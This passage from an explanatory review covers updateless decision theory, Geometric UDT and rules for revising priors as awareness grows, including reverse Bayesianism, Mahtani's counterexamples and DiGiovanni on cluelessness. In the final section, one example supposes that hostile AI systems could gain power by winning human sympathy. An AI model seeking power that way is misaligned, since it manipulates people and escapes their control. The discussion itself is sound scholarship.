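The two branches bargain by a rule from the mathematician John Nash. They choose the outcome for which the product of their gains is largest, where a gain is measured against having no agreement. Demski assumes that each branch would get $0 without an agreement, so its gain is the amount of money it ends up with.

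| Payments | Money if tails | Money if heads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice. An ordinary updateless agent would pay all five times. This would raise its average across the two branches from $10,400 to $25,250, but it would have nothing in the heads branch.

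The result depends heavily on what happens without an agreement. If each branch could keep its $500, the heads branch would only lose by paying, so it would never agree. Demski recognizes that this branch gets nothing in return and asks the reader to imagine the payments as part of a larger bargain.

*Geometric UDT* replaces the $0 with a fallback, which is the policy that an updateful agent would follow. For each hypothesis H, the gain from a policy is its expected utility if H is true, minus the fallback's expected utility if H is true. The agent chooses the policy with the largest product:

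(gain under H₁) × (gain under H₂) × … × (gain under Hₙ).

No hypothesis may do worse than it would under the fallback. This has to be a separate requirement because, as one commenter noticed, multiplying two losses gives a positive number. In a variant, Demski raises each hypothesis's gain to the power of that hypothesis's probability, so that the answer depends less on how one divides the prior into hypotheses.

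Bargaining helps when each world can produce more utility for the other hypothesis than for its own. Suppose each world can produce 100 units of utility for its own hypothesis or 200 for the other. Under the fallback, each world produces utility for its own hypothesis, so each hypothesis gets 100. If each world produces utility for the other hypothesis instead, each hypothesis gets 200. Each gains 100 over the fallback, so the product of the gains is 100 × 100 = 10,000, and no other policy has a higher product.

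In the second puppies-and-rainbows case, by contrast, the fallback is already on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no policy can raise one hypothesis's payoff without lowering the other's. Let s be the number of worlds' worth of rainbows that the AI makes, from 0 to 2. The rainbow hypothesis gets 100 × s and the puppy hypothesis gets 90 × (2 − s). Under the fallback, s is 1, so they get 100 and 90. Raising s lowers the puppy hypothesis's payoff, and lowering s lowers the rainbow hypothesis's payoff. Geometric UDT therefore keeps to the fallback or picks another policy with the same payoffs, giving up the 5 units of expected utility it could have gained by always making rainbows.

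Demski describes this as replacing the agent's "honest" prior with a "fair" one. The policy Geometric UDT chooses is still optimal under some prior, but not under the prior with even odds. Here the fair prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19, or about 47%, which makes all four policies equally good.

Demski admits that the method works badly if two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes. Any policy that is better than the fallback under one is worse under the other, so the only permitted policies are those that do exactly as well as the fallback under both. Both gains are then zero, which makes the whole product zero and leaves the agent indifferent between the fallback and a policy that would be better under every other hypothesis. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no permitted policy can improve on the fallback under any of them. Demski expects this to be common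 with machine learning, and suggests satisfying only a coalition of hypotheses that is very likely to include human values.

### Whether always making rainbows is a mistake

In the comments on *Geometric UDT*, cousin_it objected that always making rainbows is the right answer. If it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world the agent is in, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make.

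Demski agreed, provided that people really want an even mixture of rainbows and puppies. But if the even odds represent uncertainty about what they want, always making rainbows risks an avoidable catastrophe. Demski thought the main question was whether to maximize one's explicit estimate of expected utility, or to do what one knows is better by one's true values without knowing what those values are.

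The numbers in the example support cousin_it. If people value rainbows in both worlds, always making rainbows is worth 200 and Geometric UDT gets 100. If they value puppies, the figures are 0 and 90. Geometric UDT is therefore better only if people value puppies. The claim that it never does worse holds only if we count just the world that actually exists, which drops the assumption that caused the problem. Geometric UDT does guarantee that neither hypothesis about people's values scores lower than it would with an updateful AI. That guarantee may well be worth giving up 5 units of expected utility for the sake of caution or fairness, but someone who simply maximizes expected utility has no reason to accept the loss.

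Another commenter suggested instead giving the AI the goal of making its own output match whatever values it observes. Each hypothesis would then concern only its own world, and ordinary updatelessness would work.

Geometric UDT also leaves open which facts the agent should learn from, because this depends on how the prior is divided into hypotheses. In the original coin game, suppose the hypotheses are "heads" and "tails". The fallback is to refuse, and paying is $100 worse than refusing under heads, so the agent refuses. Suppose instead that the hypotheses are different candidate priors, all of which treat the coin as fair. Paying then gains $450 in expectation under each of them, so the agent pays, as it would if it were updateless about the coin.

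### Soto's trade-off

Soto argues that the choice between learning and committing has no general solution. Letting an action depend on a fact helps an agent respond to its situation, but also lets others influence what it does, as when the normal predictor dares and so makes Alice swerve. The same trade-off arises for every fact an agent might learn, including mathematical ones. Full updatelessness and full updatefulness are the extremes, with infinitely many partly updateless theories between them that differ in which facts the agent updates on.

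Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the conflict by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned, including the facts it meant to disregard. If the decision didn't depend on all of this, the agent would be updateless. The conflict remains because agents are usually unaware of many of the situations they will face. It would disappear if an agent knew every situation in which a fact would be useful. If the fact were useful only for answering a quiz-show question, for example, the agent could resolve to use it there and nowhere else.

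Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, objected to the idea that updateless agents are afraid of information. He wrote that for them, learning means responding to new information as their past self would have wanted. In his view, they never need to remain ignorant unless some perverse agent punishes them for knowing something, at a loss to itself. For example, a closed-minded Alice can safely watch the predictor's car, because seeing the predictor dare won't change her move.

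Soto agreed, and said that describing updateless agents as scared had been partly a caricature. The agent must use its prior to decide whether its actions should depend on the information, before it knows whether that dependence will be harmful. Agents with different priors will decide differently and may then fail to coordinate, much like agents with different ideas of fairness. Soto knew of no convincing argument that most superintelligent AIs would end up with beliefs that let them coordinate.

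Yudkowsky is right that knowing something doesn't in itself harm an updateless agent, but that isn't enough for Alice to decide whether to swerve. What her past self would have wanted depends on how likely it thought crazy predictors were. If it had never thought of them, it had no wish about how she should respond to one.

In the comments on Demski's 2024 post, Soto said that an agent must either update, and so be able to fall into traps, or not update, and be stuck with its prior forever. Demski answered that an agent can update on some facts and not on others, for instance by paying the being only a limited number of times. Soto replied that for any particular fact the choice is as stark as before. By then they disagreed more about what to do next than about the trade-off.

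Soto also doubted that learning which prior one endorses is a safe exception, because someone could punish an agent for learning that too. Since no theory can separate safe updates from unsafe ones in general, Soto wanted to study particular cases, such as which ways of getting information from people are reliably safe and which lines of reasoning tend to uncover traps, though this research might itself spring some of the traps. Demski was willing to assume that nobody punishes such learning, as long as the resulting theory still behaved reasonably if somebody did. Theories built on simplified assumptions often hold up under more realistic ones, as Newton's theory of gravity mostly did after general relativity.

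## How to extend a prior to possibilities newly thought of

When an open-minded agent thinks of a new possibility, it has to extend its prior to include it. Macé and colleagues assume that the agent has a method for doing this but don't supply one. The best-known candidate is reverse Bayesianism, a rule that keeps the probability ratios between the old possibilities unchanged. For example, the tenant gave credences of 0.3 to a steep rise in rent, 0.3 to a small rise and 0.4 to no rise before she thought of a sale. If she gives the sale 0.1, her other credences become 0.27, 0.27 and 0.36.

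### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø (2010; journal version 2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, write the rule as

π(s) / π(s′) = π*(s) / π*(s′),

where π is the old probability, π* is the new one, and s and s′ are any two states that the person already considered possible. The name comes from a comparison with conditionalization, which removes possibilities and scales up the rest by a common factor. Reverse Bayesianism adds possibilities and scales down the old ones by a common factor.

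In their framework, a state specifies the consequence of every available act, so two acts and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence adds five more states, and the rule applies to the original four. Discovering a third act instead splits each of the four states in two. If s was twice as probable as s′, the two states that replace s must together be twice as probable as the two that replace s′.

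Sometimes a discovery adds no new states but leads a person to consider possible a state she had ruled out. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. Someone who had assigned probability zero to a link between the bowls and the disease could never raise that probability by conditionalization. Reverse Bayesianism allows her to raise it by scaling down the probabilities of the other states by the same factor.

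Karni and Vierø derive the rule from conditions on choice, most of which are the standard axioms of expected utility applied at each level of awareness. For new consequences, the crucial addition is an axiom called awareness consistency. Under this axiom, if two acts have the same result as each other in every new state, discovering a new consequence should not change which of them the person prefers.

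An example shows how this leads to the ratio rule. Suppose someone thinks the next ball drawn from an urn is twice as likely to be red as blue. If each dollar matters to her as much as the last, she is indifferent between winning $10 on red and winning $20 on blue. Then she discovers that the ball might be green. Neither bet pays anything on green, so awareness consistency requires her to remain indifferent. She is indifferent only if 10 × P(red) = 20 × P(blue), so she must still think red is twice as likely as blue, whatever probability she gives to green.

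The axiom is plausible if the discovery has no bearing on the old possibilities. But someone who thinks green balls are usually found with blue ones will now prefer the bet on blue, and has no reason to accept the axiom. The derivation shows what changing the ratios commits her to, but it doesn't show that changing them is a mistake, and critics have described cases in which changing them seems reasonable.

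Karni and Vierø (2013) show in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* that the rule still holds for people who have definite probabilities but don't maximize expected utility. Dietrich derives a parallel rule without assuming lotteries with known odds, and also lets utilities change with awareness.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) generalizes the theory to allow discoveries that rule out old states. In one example, an injured athlete thinks a painkiller would give him an even chance of competing next month instead of next year. He then learns that the drug is highly addictive, so taking it would rule out competing next month and might end his career. The rule now preserves probability ratios only between old states that are still possible. Only one of his two original states remains, so there is no ratio to preserve, and the rule does not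 determine what probability he should give to the drug ending his career.

### The new possibility's share

The rule never determines the new possibility's probability, even when several old ones remain. In Schipper's version of the urn, someone gives probability 1/2 to red, 1/4 to blue and 1/4 to a colour she hasn't seen. After drawing a green ball, she divides that last 1/4 into 1/16 for green and 3/16 for any further new colour. This keeps red twice as likely as blue, but so would many other ways of revising her probabilities.

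| Revision | Red | Blue | Green | Another new colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schipper's example | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 3/16 |
| Green takes half of the unseen quarter | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Green takes half of the total | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

The first two revisions also keep the old probabilities of red and blue. Karni and Vierø do not require this when the list of consequences grows.

Alice, the driver in the game of Chicken, at first thinks only of the normal predictor. With only one original possibility, there are no ratios to preserve, so when she thinks of the crazy type she may give it any probability she likes. Whether she should dare or swerve depends on that probability. She should dare if it is 0.05 and swerve if it is 0.2.

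Suppose she gives the crazy type a probability of 0.2 and then thinks of bluffers, who swerve at the last moment if she doesn't. The rule keeps the normal type four times as likely as the crazy one. If she gives bluffers a probability of b, the probability of the crazy type falls to 0.2 × (1 − b), and daring is worth −2 × (1 − b). Swerving is worth −1, so daring is better only if b is above 1/2, and the rule doesn't constrain b.

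Karni and Vierø concede that their theory does not predict the probability of new events, but they deny that this is a serious limitation, since standard Bayesian theory doesn't supply a prior either. In Savage's version, an observer infers a person's prior from her choices, and could infer the probability of green from the choices she makes after discovering it. This is a good reply for economists who want to describe behaviour, but it doesn't help Alice, who needs the probability to choose.

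### Setting a prior after the fact

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, also keep the ratios between old hypotheses, but they give a fuller account of where a new hypothesis gets its probability. They start from the puzzle of how evidence we already have can support a theory we think of later. The food inspector faces this puzzle when she thinks of contamination only after testing the dishes, because conditionalizing again on results she already knows would not change her probabilities.

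Their solution relies on a catch-all with a prior of τ, a symbol that stands for some unspecified number between 0 and 1. The stated hypotheses share the remaining 1 − τ. At first the inspector considers two, that the restaurant keeps the hygiene rules and that it breaks them, and gives each (1 − τ)/2. When she thinks of contamination, she "shaves" it off the catch-all:

τ = prior of contamination + τ′,

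where τ′ is the prior of the smaller catch-all that remains. She sets the prior of contamination retroactively, as if she had thought of it before ordering any food. If she considers all three hypotheses equally likely, each gets (1 − τ′)/3.

The inspector can now apply the old test results to all three hypotheses, which makes contamination 3,125 times as probable as a breach. The results support the new hypothesis because she now includes it in the comparison.

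Wenmackers and Romeijn also consider a simpler "silent" version that leaves out the catch-all. The inspector would pick a present credence for contamination and scale down the others. They think this gives her too much freedom, because she could pick a number without consulting the test results. They recommend staying silent about the catch-all until the list of hypotheses changes, and then calculating the new credences from the retroactive prior.

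An open-minded updateless agent carries out only the first half of this procedure, setting the retroactive prior but not conditionalizing on the old evidence. Its choice of prior therefore matters more, because the evidence will not correct a poor one. The inspector, who did conditionalize, could have given contamination a thousandth of the prior she gave a breach of the rules, and contamination would still have ended up about three times as probable as a breach.

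Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest basing the retroactive prior on base rates and other objective information, and otherwise leave it to considerations outside their theory. Leaving τ without a number answers Earman's worry that less and less probability will be left in a catch-all for each new theory. But it also means the inspector can only compare the hypotheses she has stated, a limitation Wenmackers and Romeijn accept. Alice accepts the same limitation when she calculates as if the types of predictor she has thought of were the only ones.

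### Whether the arguments for conditionalization carry over

An agent would have a strong reason to follow a rule for awareness growth if the rule had the same kind of support as conditionalization. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew (2022) applies six arguments for conditionalization to awareness growth. Three concern the practical results of acting on one's credences. The other three have the same structure but concern accuracy, which is how close credences come to 1 for truths and 0 for falsehoods.

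Pettigrew first sets aside the view that a body of evidence always determines a single rational set of credences. People who hold this view need no rule for revising old credences, since they can work out the right ones from scratch for the larger set of possibilities. Macé and colleagues similarly hope for principles that assign a prior to any awareness state. Extending a prior is harder for those who think more than one prior can be rational.

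Peter Brown argues for conditionalization on the grounds that, among plans for responding to evidence, planning to conditionalize has the highest expected utility according to the agent's prior. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace make the same argument with accuracy in place of utility. To calculate these expectations, the agent has to know what evidence it would receive in each possible world. But its descriptions of those worlds don't specify which new ideas it would have in them, so it can't calculate the expected value of a plan for responding to those ideas. These arguments therefore place no constraint on the agent's new credences when its awareness grows, a result Pettigrew calls Anything Goes.

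Someone might fill the gap by extending the agent's prior to cover the ways its awareness could grow. The arguments would then require the agent to keep all its old credences. Pettigrew objects that this begs the question, because the dispute is about whether the new credences should extend the old prior.

David Lewis argued from betting losses instead. An agent's present credences must be a weighted average of the credences it might later adopt, or else it will accept bets now and later that together lose money whatever happens. R. A. Briggs and Pettigrew have a version based on accuracy, in which an agent that violates this requirement could have had other credences that would have been more accurate whatever happened. Pettigrew calls the requirement the Weak Reflection Principle. It resembles Steele and Stefánsson's Awareness Reflection and applies to awareness growth, but it rules out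 very little.

Suppose someone gives a credence of 1/2 to her friend Jan being on the political left and 1/2 to Jan being on the right. If she came to divide the left into socialists and communists, her credence in the left would drop to 5/12. If she instead came to divide the right into social and fiscal conservatives, it would rise to 7/12. She has no reason for either change, but the principle allows them because they average out at 1/2. The principle is even weaker as a test of what she actually does, because one can always imagine another response that would have balanced hers.

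The strictest result comes from an argument by Dmitri Gallow, which also has a practical counterpart. The agent should adopt whichever credences have the highest expected accuracy according to its prior, ignoring worlds that the evidence has ruled out. If it has learned nothing and has only split an old possibility, the evidence has ruled out no worlds, so its old credences still have the highest expected accuracy and it should keep them. Pettigrew calls this norm Conservatism. For refinement, it agrees with reverse Bayesianism, because when the old possibilities cover everything, preserving the ratios between their probabilities also preserves the probabilities themselves.

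Gallow's argument fails for expansion. The agent has discovered that its old possibilities did not cover everything, so it can no longer use its prior over them to calculate an expectation, and again any new prior is allowed. Reverse Bayesianism therefore has the least support for expansion, which is where Alice most needs it. But if, as de Canson holds, every expansion is really a refinement, then Gallow's argument does apply, and Alice must keep her credence in the normal type and take the crazy type's probability from "some other type".

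Pettigrew considers Conservatism too strict even for refinement. Gallow's argument works only while the prior has authority for the person who holds it. If several priors were rational to begin with, a person's own prior has authority only because it is how she sees the world. Illness or bereavement can make people stand back from their beliefs, and so can a new idea, such as the hypothesis that a demon is deceiving them about everything. Evidence does this less often, because people have usually considered in advance that they might receive it, which they can't do with a specific new idea.

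Usually only some of a person's credences lose their authority. Someone who first hears of leftists may reconsider her view of Jan's politics, but not her estimate of how many white rhinos survive. Pettigrew suggests that credences tend to lose their authority when someone realizes that she would have started from different ones (her "ur-priors") if she had known of the possibility all along. He means this as a description of people, not as a norm.

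Sometimes, though, she has to change her old credences. Suppose she gave 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative, and now realizes that Jan might be a leftist. If she kept those credences, she would be willing to pay £1 for each of three bets, one on each old possibility, with each paying £3 if she won. She would break even if Jan is any of the three and lose £3 if Jan is a leftist, so she could lose but never gain.

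One objection to letting people abandon their priors is that their credences could then change for no reason. Suppose someone's credence in rain tomorrow goes from 0.2 to 0.6, although she has learned nothing and thought of nothing new. If we measure inaccuracy by squared error, summed over the two times, a constant credence of 0.4 would have been less inaccurate by 0.08 whether or not it rains. Pettigrew replies that she can no longer choose a constant 0.4, because she has already held a credence of 0.2. Keeping that credence will prove better than switching to 0.6 only if the day is dry. Open-minded agents, similarly, can choose only among policies that agree with what they have already done.

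Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains our response to awareness growth much less than our response to evidence. Two agents with the same prior could therefore think of the same new possibility, revise their priors differently, and both be rational. This makes open-minded agents harder to predict, even for an observer who knows their original prior and what they have since thought of.

### An agent that doubts its prior

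Pettigrew gives no rule for when a prior should lose its authority. Schipper models one way this could happen and shows that even slight doubt about a prior can make an agent appear to break the ratio rule.

The agent in the model has first-order beliefs about the world and second-order beliefs about which prior is right. It acts on the prior it considers most probable, an idea Schipper adapts from Pietro Ortoleva's work on unexpected news. Suppose the agent has thought only of p, and is 90% confident in a prior that gives p a probability of 1/2 and 10% confident in one that gives p a probability of 2/3. It then acts on the first prior and treats p and not-p as equally likely.

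Then it becomes aware of q, which splits each of its two states in two. The ratio rule allows many ways of extending each prior to the four new states. Suppose the agent considers ten extensions of its favoured prior, which all keep p at 1/2 but divide that 1/2 differently between q and not-q. If it spreads its 90% confidence in that prior evenly over them, each gets 9%. It considers only one extension of the other prior, with probabilities of 3/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6 for "both", "p only", "q only" and "neither". That extension gets the whole 10%, so it is now the most probable, and the agent adopts it.

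An observer sees the agent go from treating p and not-p as equally likely to treating p as twice as likely, which appears to violate reverse Bayesianism. But every extension the agent considered obeys the rule, and so do its second-order beliefs. The same thing can happen even if the agent is 99% confident in its favoured prior, because it could divide that confidence among a hundred extensions, giving each 0.99%, which is less than the 1% for the alternative.

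The result depends on the ratio rule leaving the extension open and on the agent picking a single prior instead of averaging over them. An agent that averaged would give p a probability of 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.52, both before and after thinking of q. Schipper acknowledges that picking the most probable prior is not quite Bayesian. He suggests using the model for "transformative" experiences and ideas, which make people reconsider the basis of their beliefs, and the ordinary rule for less disruptive discoveries. He still expects reverse Bayesianism to become more useful in economics, particularly for studying how the best contracts change as people become more aware.

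### How people revise their beliefs in experiments

Karni and Vierø's original theory includes an axiom that attitudes to risk do not change with awareness. Someone who prefers one lottery to another, when both have known odds and familiar prizes, should still prefer it after discovering a new prize. Schipper reports that he and Ma (2017) tested this assumption and could not reject it, though their participants only became aware of extra outcomes in some lotteries, which is a minor change in awareness. Araujo and Piermont (2023) have also tested it. Karni and colleagues report that Dominiak and Tserenjigmid have since proved that the assumption follows from the other axioms. Evidence against it would therefore count against the whole theory, but confirming it would not show that people satisfy awareness consistency, the axiom that produces the ratios.

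In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020) tested the ratios directly in two experiments, which were pre-registered according to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper. In the first, an urn held 24 balls marked with a prize of 80 tokens (€4) and 36 marked with a prize of 190 tokens (€9.50). Participants did not know the proportions, but they watched 20 draws with replacement. They then estimated the probability of each prize and named the lowest price at which they would sell a gamble on the urn. Next, the researchers revealed a second urn containing a higher or lower prize, added its contents to the first, and asked for new estimates and prices.

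Some participants were warned that new prizes might appear. Before the second urn appeared, both groups on average gave zero probability to any prize they had not seen. Afterwards, the warned group began to allow for further surprises. Both groups revised their estimates much as reverse Bayesianism requires. The warned group also put a higher price on the gamble, which suggests that the unknown made them hopeful rather than fearful.

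In the second experiment, participants drew marbles from an urn without being told which colours it might contain. They also stated how likely they thought "any other possible outcome" was. They made some well-known errors in ordinary Bayesian updating, but Becker and colleagues again found no systematic departure from the ratio rule. Participants thought new colours were less likely as they drew more marbles, though about a third still expected one after 30 draws. The researchers found no relationship in either experiment between cognitive ability and how people formed or revised their beliefs.

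These experiments test the rule where it is easiest to defend, because part of the old situation stays the same after the surprise. Becker and colleagues give the example of an urn with 50 black and 50 white marbles, to which someone adds an unknown number of red ones. Black and white remain equally likely, so changing their ratio would be a mistake. Alice has no such guarantee about predictors. The published version of the research, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), also covers situations in which a new regime might have replaced the old one. In those situations, participants eventually abandoned their old model for a completely different one.

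## Whether becoming aware of a hypothesis is itself evidence

Reverse Bayesianism assumes that becoming aware of a new hypothesis doesn't change the relative probabilities of the old ones. This assumption can fail because of the new hypothesis's content. For example, if testing kits mostly get contaminated in dirty kitchens, then the food inspector who thinks of contamination should also consider a breach of the hygiene rules more likely relative to compliance. Whether the fact that she thought of contamination is itself evidence is a separate question. If she thought of it because the seal on her kit was broken, she has a reason to believe it that she would lack if the idea had come to her at random.

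### The other tenant and the other tails

In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, Mahtani (2021) describes a guest in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. The guest hears someone singing in the shower, and has credence 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Bob is the only tenant she knows of, so her credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to her that there might be another tenant.

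If she keeps all her old ratios, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally probable, so the other tenant gets zero probability. Applying the rule only to incompatible propositions gives the same result. "The landlord" and "a tenant" must stay equal, and since they cover every case, each stays at 0.5. "The landlord" and "Bob" must also stay equal, so Bob gets 0.5 and the other tenant gets zero. The sensible response is to keep the landlord and Bob equally probable and let the probability of "a tenant" rise.

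In Mahtani's second case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. The observer thinks the tails side always shows a lion, so she gives 0.5 to heads, 0.5 to tails and 0.5 to the lion. Then she becomes aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. She should keep heads and tails equal and take the probability of Stonehenge entirely from the lion. If she kept heads and the lion equal, as the guest did with the landlord and Bob, she would think tails more likely than heads, even though the coin is fair.

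The table gives the new possibility a probability of 0.2 in both cases, for illustration.

| | Landlord / heads | Bob / lion | Other tenant / Stonehenge | Any tenant / tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, in both cases | 0.5 | 0.5 | not considered | 0.5 |
| After, in the shower case | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| After, in the coin case | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The two cases begin with the same credences and have the same logical structure, so Mahtani doubts that any formal restriction on the rule could give the right answer in both.

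Alice's choice in the game of Chicken can depend on the same ambiguity. When she thought of bluffers and gave them probability 0.6, she scaled down both old types in proportion and so went back to daring. But she might instead regard bluffers as a kind of normal opponent, much as Stonehenge is a kind of tails. She would then take the whole 0.6 from the normal type's 0.8 and leave the crazy type at 0.2. Daring would be worth −2, so she would swerve.

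Mahtani explains this by proposing that people have attitudes towards propositions they have never consciously considered. Suppose the singer shouts that he and Bob are both tenants. A guest on her first visit to what looks like shared housing would be mildly surprised, while a close friend who had stayed there many times would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so Mahtani argues that the difference must come from an attitude each already had, perhaps a credence. On this view, unconscious attitudes of the same kind determine which ratios should change. She doesn't extend the account to radically new concepts.

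This may be more than the cases require. The observer consciously knows that the coin is fair, which supports her credence of 0.5 in heads whatever is engraved on the other side. The guest's credence of 0.5 that the landlord is singing depended on there being only two possible singers. At least here, the reasons behind the credences explain the difference between the cases, but a rule that uses only the credences leaves those reasons out.

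### Restricting the rule

Mahtani's cases depend on two descriptions that the agent had treated as equivalent. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, object more simply that a new proposition can be relevant to old ones. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced they are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for him.

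Suppose he had given 0.8 to an affair and 0.2 to their being just friends. He now gives 0.5 to the party and assumes that if they are planning one, they are just friends. The old explanations share the other 0.5 in the old proportions, so an affair gets 0.4 and friendship without a party gets 0.1. Friendship now has a total of 0.6, which makes it more probable than an affair, although an affair was four times as probable before.

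If there is no party, an affair is still four times as probable as friendship. The corresponding rule, which Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Rigidity, requires the agent's new probabilities, conditional on the truth being among the old possibilities, to equal her old ones. They reject this as a general requirement too, because of cases of refinement. In one example, someone thinks the foreign film at her local cinema is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy, then realizes that its language might be simple or difficult. She gives simple language a probability of 0.8 because she considers the owner simple-minded. If she thinks 70% of films in simple language are thrillers, but only 30% of the others, her credence in a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.62. Awareness Rigidity would have kept it at 0.5, because no new possibility lies outside the old ones.

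A defender could say she is only correcting sloppy reasoning, since she already knew what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she couldn't have made the inference without first thinking of language difficulty.

In their book, Steele and Stefánsson keep a narrower principle, Restricted Reverse Bayesianism. The ratio between two old propositions A and B stays the same if both of these conditions hold:

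- The growth in awareness is evidentially irrelevant to A versus B. This means either that both are incompatible with the new possibilities, or that their ratio conditional on the new possibilities is the same as their old ratio.
- Awareness Rigidity holds for A and B in particular.

An earlier draft omitted the second condition, and Mahtani's coin was a counterexample to that draft. Heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so the draft required their probabilities to stay equal. The second condition removes the problem, because the lion's probability given that Stonehenge is not showing falls from 0.5 to 0.3/0.8, or 0.375.

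The two conditions logically imply that the ratio stays the same, so Steele and Stefánsson don't present the principle as a substantive norm. It identifies easy cases, such as that of the tenant who realizes that her flat might be sold. She can keep her old ratio between noisy and quiet neighbours because a sale has nothing to do with noise. But to apply the principle in a harder case, she must already have decided which conditional probabilities to keep, and that decision is most of what she wanted a rule for. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is probably no general rule for revising beliefs conservatively when awareness grows.

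### Revising the possibilities first

One could save the ratio rule by dividing each change into two steps. First the agent's awareness grows, with all the old ratios intact, and then she learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson consider this artificial, because nothing would explain the change of belief in the second step. Mahtani adds that if the first step gives the other tenant a probability of zero, the second can't be conditionalization.

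Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the change differently. The agent first revises her awareness state, which includes settling which new propositions correspond to which old ones. She then extends her credences, using a version of reverse Bayesianism that takes the result of this revision as given.

This might give both the observer of the coin and the guest the right answer. The observer had used "tails" and "the lion" interchangeably. If she decides that her old proposition was "tails", she keeps the ratio between heads and tails and divides the probability of tails between the lion and Stonehenge. The guest can decide that her old proposition was "Bob", keep the ratio between Bob and the landlord, and treat "a tenant" as newly distinct.

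Roussos leaves open how agents identify propositions across awareness states, but proposes that they do so conservatively, keeping any earlier reasoning about their possibilities that the discovery hasn't disturbed. This may favour the right choice in the coin example, since a second engraving doesn't disturb the division into heads and tails. Roussos calls the proposal partial and works it out only for a special case.

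The proposal saves the rule from Mahtani's counterexamples, but by moving the hard judgement into the first stage. If Alice asks whether bluffers are a kind of normal opponent, she is already asking which existing hypothesis should lose probability to them. It's also unclear how the proposal would help with the cinema example, where "thriller" and "comedy" seem to be the same propositions before and after awareness grows, yet the ratio of their probabilities still changes.

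### How the idea came to mind

Thinking of a hypothesis is evidence for it if someone is more likely to think of it when it is true than when it is false. Whether this holds depends on how the idea arose.

Suppose a broken seal makes the inspector think of contamination, and a broken seal is ten times as likely on a contaminated kit as on a clean one. If the right prior for contamination was 0.05, its probability given the broken seal is about 34%. But she might already have raised her prior to 34% because the seal gave her the idea. If she then conditionalizes on the seal, she counts it twice and arrives at 84%. People also look for hypotheses that explain what has just surprised them, so the ones they find will usually fit the surprise well, and that fit is no reason to set the prior higher.

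When someone else suggests a hypothesis, it matters whether they would have suggested it even if it were false. A restaurant owner facing a fine will blame the testing kit whether or not it is contaminated, so the suggestion is little evidence of contamination. A friend who mentions a surprise party may have been invited to it, in which case the suggestion is good evidence.

An idea that comes unprompted is harder to assess. Mahtani points out that propositions can come to mind without anyone becoming more or less convinced of them. Sometimes credences do shift without new evidence, as when a philosopher who has long been considering three propositions suddenly sees how they are related. Mahtani treats this as a general problem for Bayesians, not one specific to awareness growth. If the inspector would have been just as likely to think of contamination had the kit been clean, the thought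 is no evidence about the kit, though it may still be evidence that she tends to overlook possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that people who have overlooked possibilities in complicated situations before should expect to do so again in similar ones.

### Discovery as a biased sample

It is harder to say what a discovery implies about possibilities that nobody has thought of yet. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) considers people who want to choose actions by their total consequences for everyone. Someone campaigning for the welfare of digital minds might realize that her campaign could help hostile AI systems gain power by winning them human sympathy. DiGiovanni asks whether, and by how much, she should now be more pessimistic about the consequences she hasn't thought of. To answer using Bayes' rule, she would need to know how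 likely she was to make this discovery, given each way the undiscovered consequences might be.

DiGiovanni thinks she can't know this with any useful precision, because the hypotheses that occur to people are a biased sample. People are more likely to think of the ones that interest them, and much depends on whom they talk to, what they happen to read, and which ideas caught on early in their community.

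Suppose an action has 20 undiscovered considerations in its favour and 20 equally weighty ones against it. A person who notices 30% of the favourable ones and 10% of the others will find six for and two against. Of the remaining considerations, 14 favour the action and 18 oppose it, so she would be wrong to expect the same three-to-one ratio among them. To correct for the bias in what she notices, she would have to know its direction and size. DiGiovanni therefore represents her beliefs by a set of probability distributions, and allows her to prefer one action to another only if it is better under all of them. DiGiovanni argues that, under this rule, no action is preferable to any other when judged by its total consequences.

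A common reply is that the unknown consequences cancel out in expectation, because nobody knows whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, attributes versions of this reply to MacAskill and Soares. DiGiovanni answers that the symmetry breaks as soon as someone discovers one new consequence, since the discovery should change her beliefs about the rest. One reader called this great news, because it implies that people have information about the consequences they haven't noticed.

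The reader has a point, but we can have information without knowing what it supports. In the example, six discoveries against two might mean that the action is good or that the search was biased. Nor does DiGiovanni's answer show that it was a mistake to assume symmetry before anyone had discovered anything. If a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, the first toss breaks the symmetry, but even odds were right until then. The answer is persuasive because everyone making these decisions has already discovered a good deal.

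Another objection is that people's intuitions about which action is better need only be slightly more reliable than chance. DiGiovanni replies that those intuitions may reflect the same biased sample.

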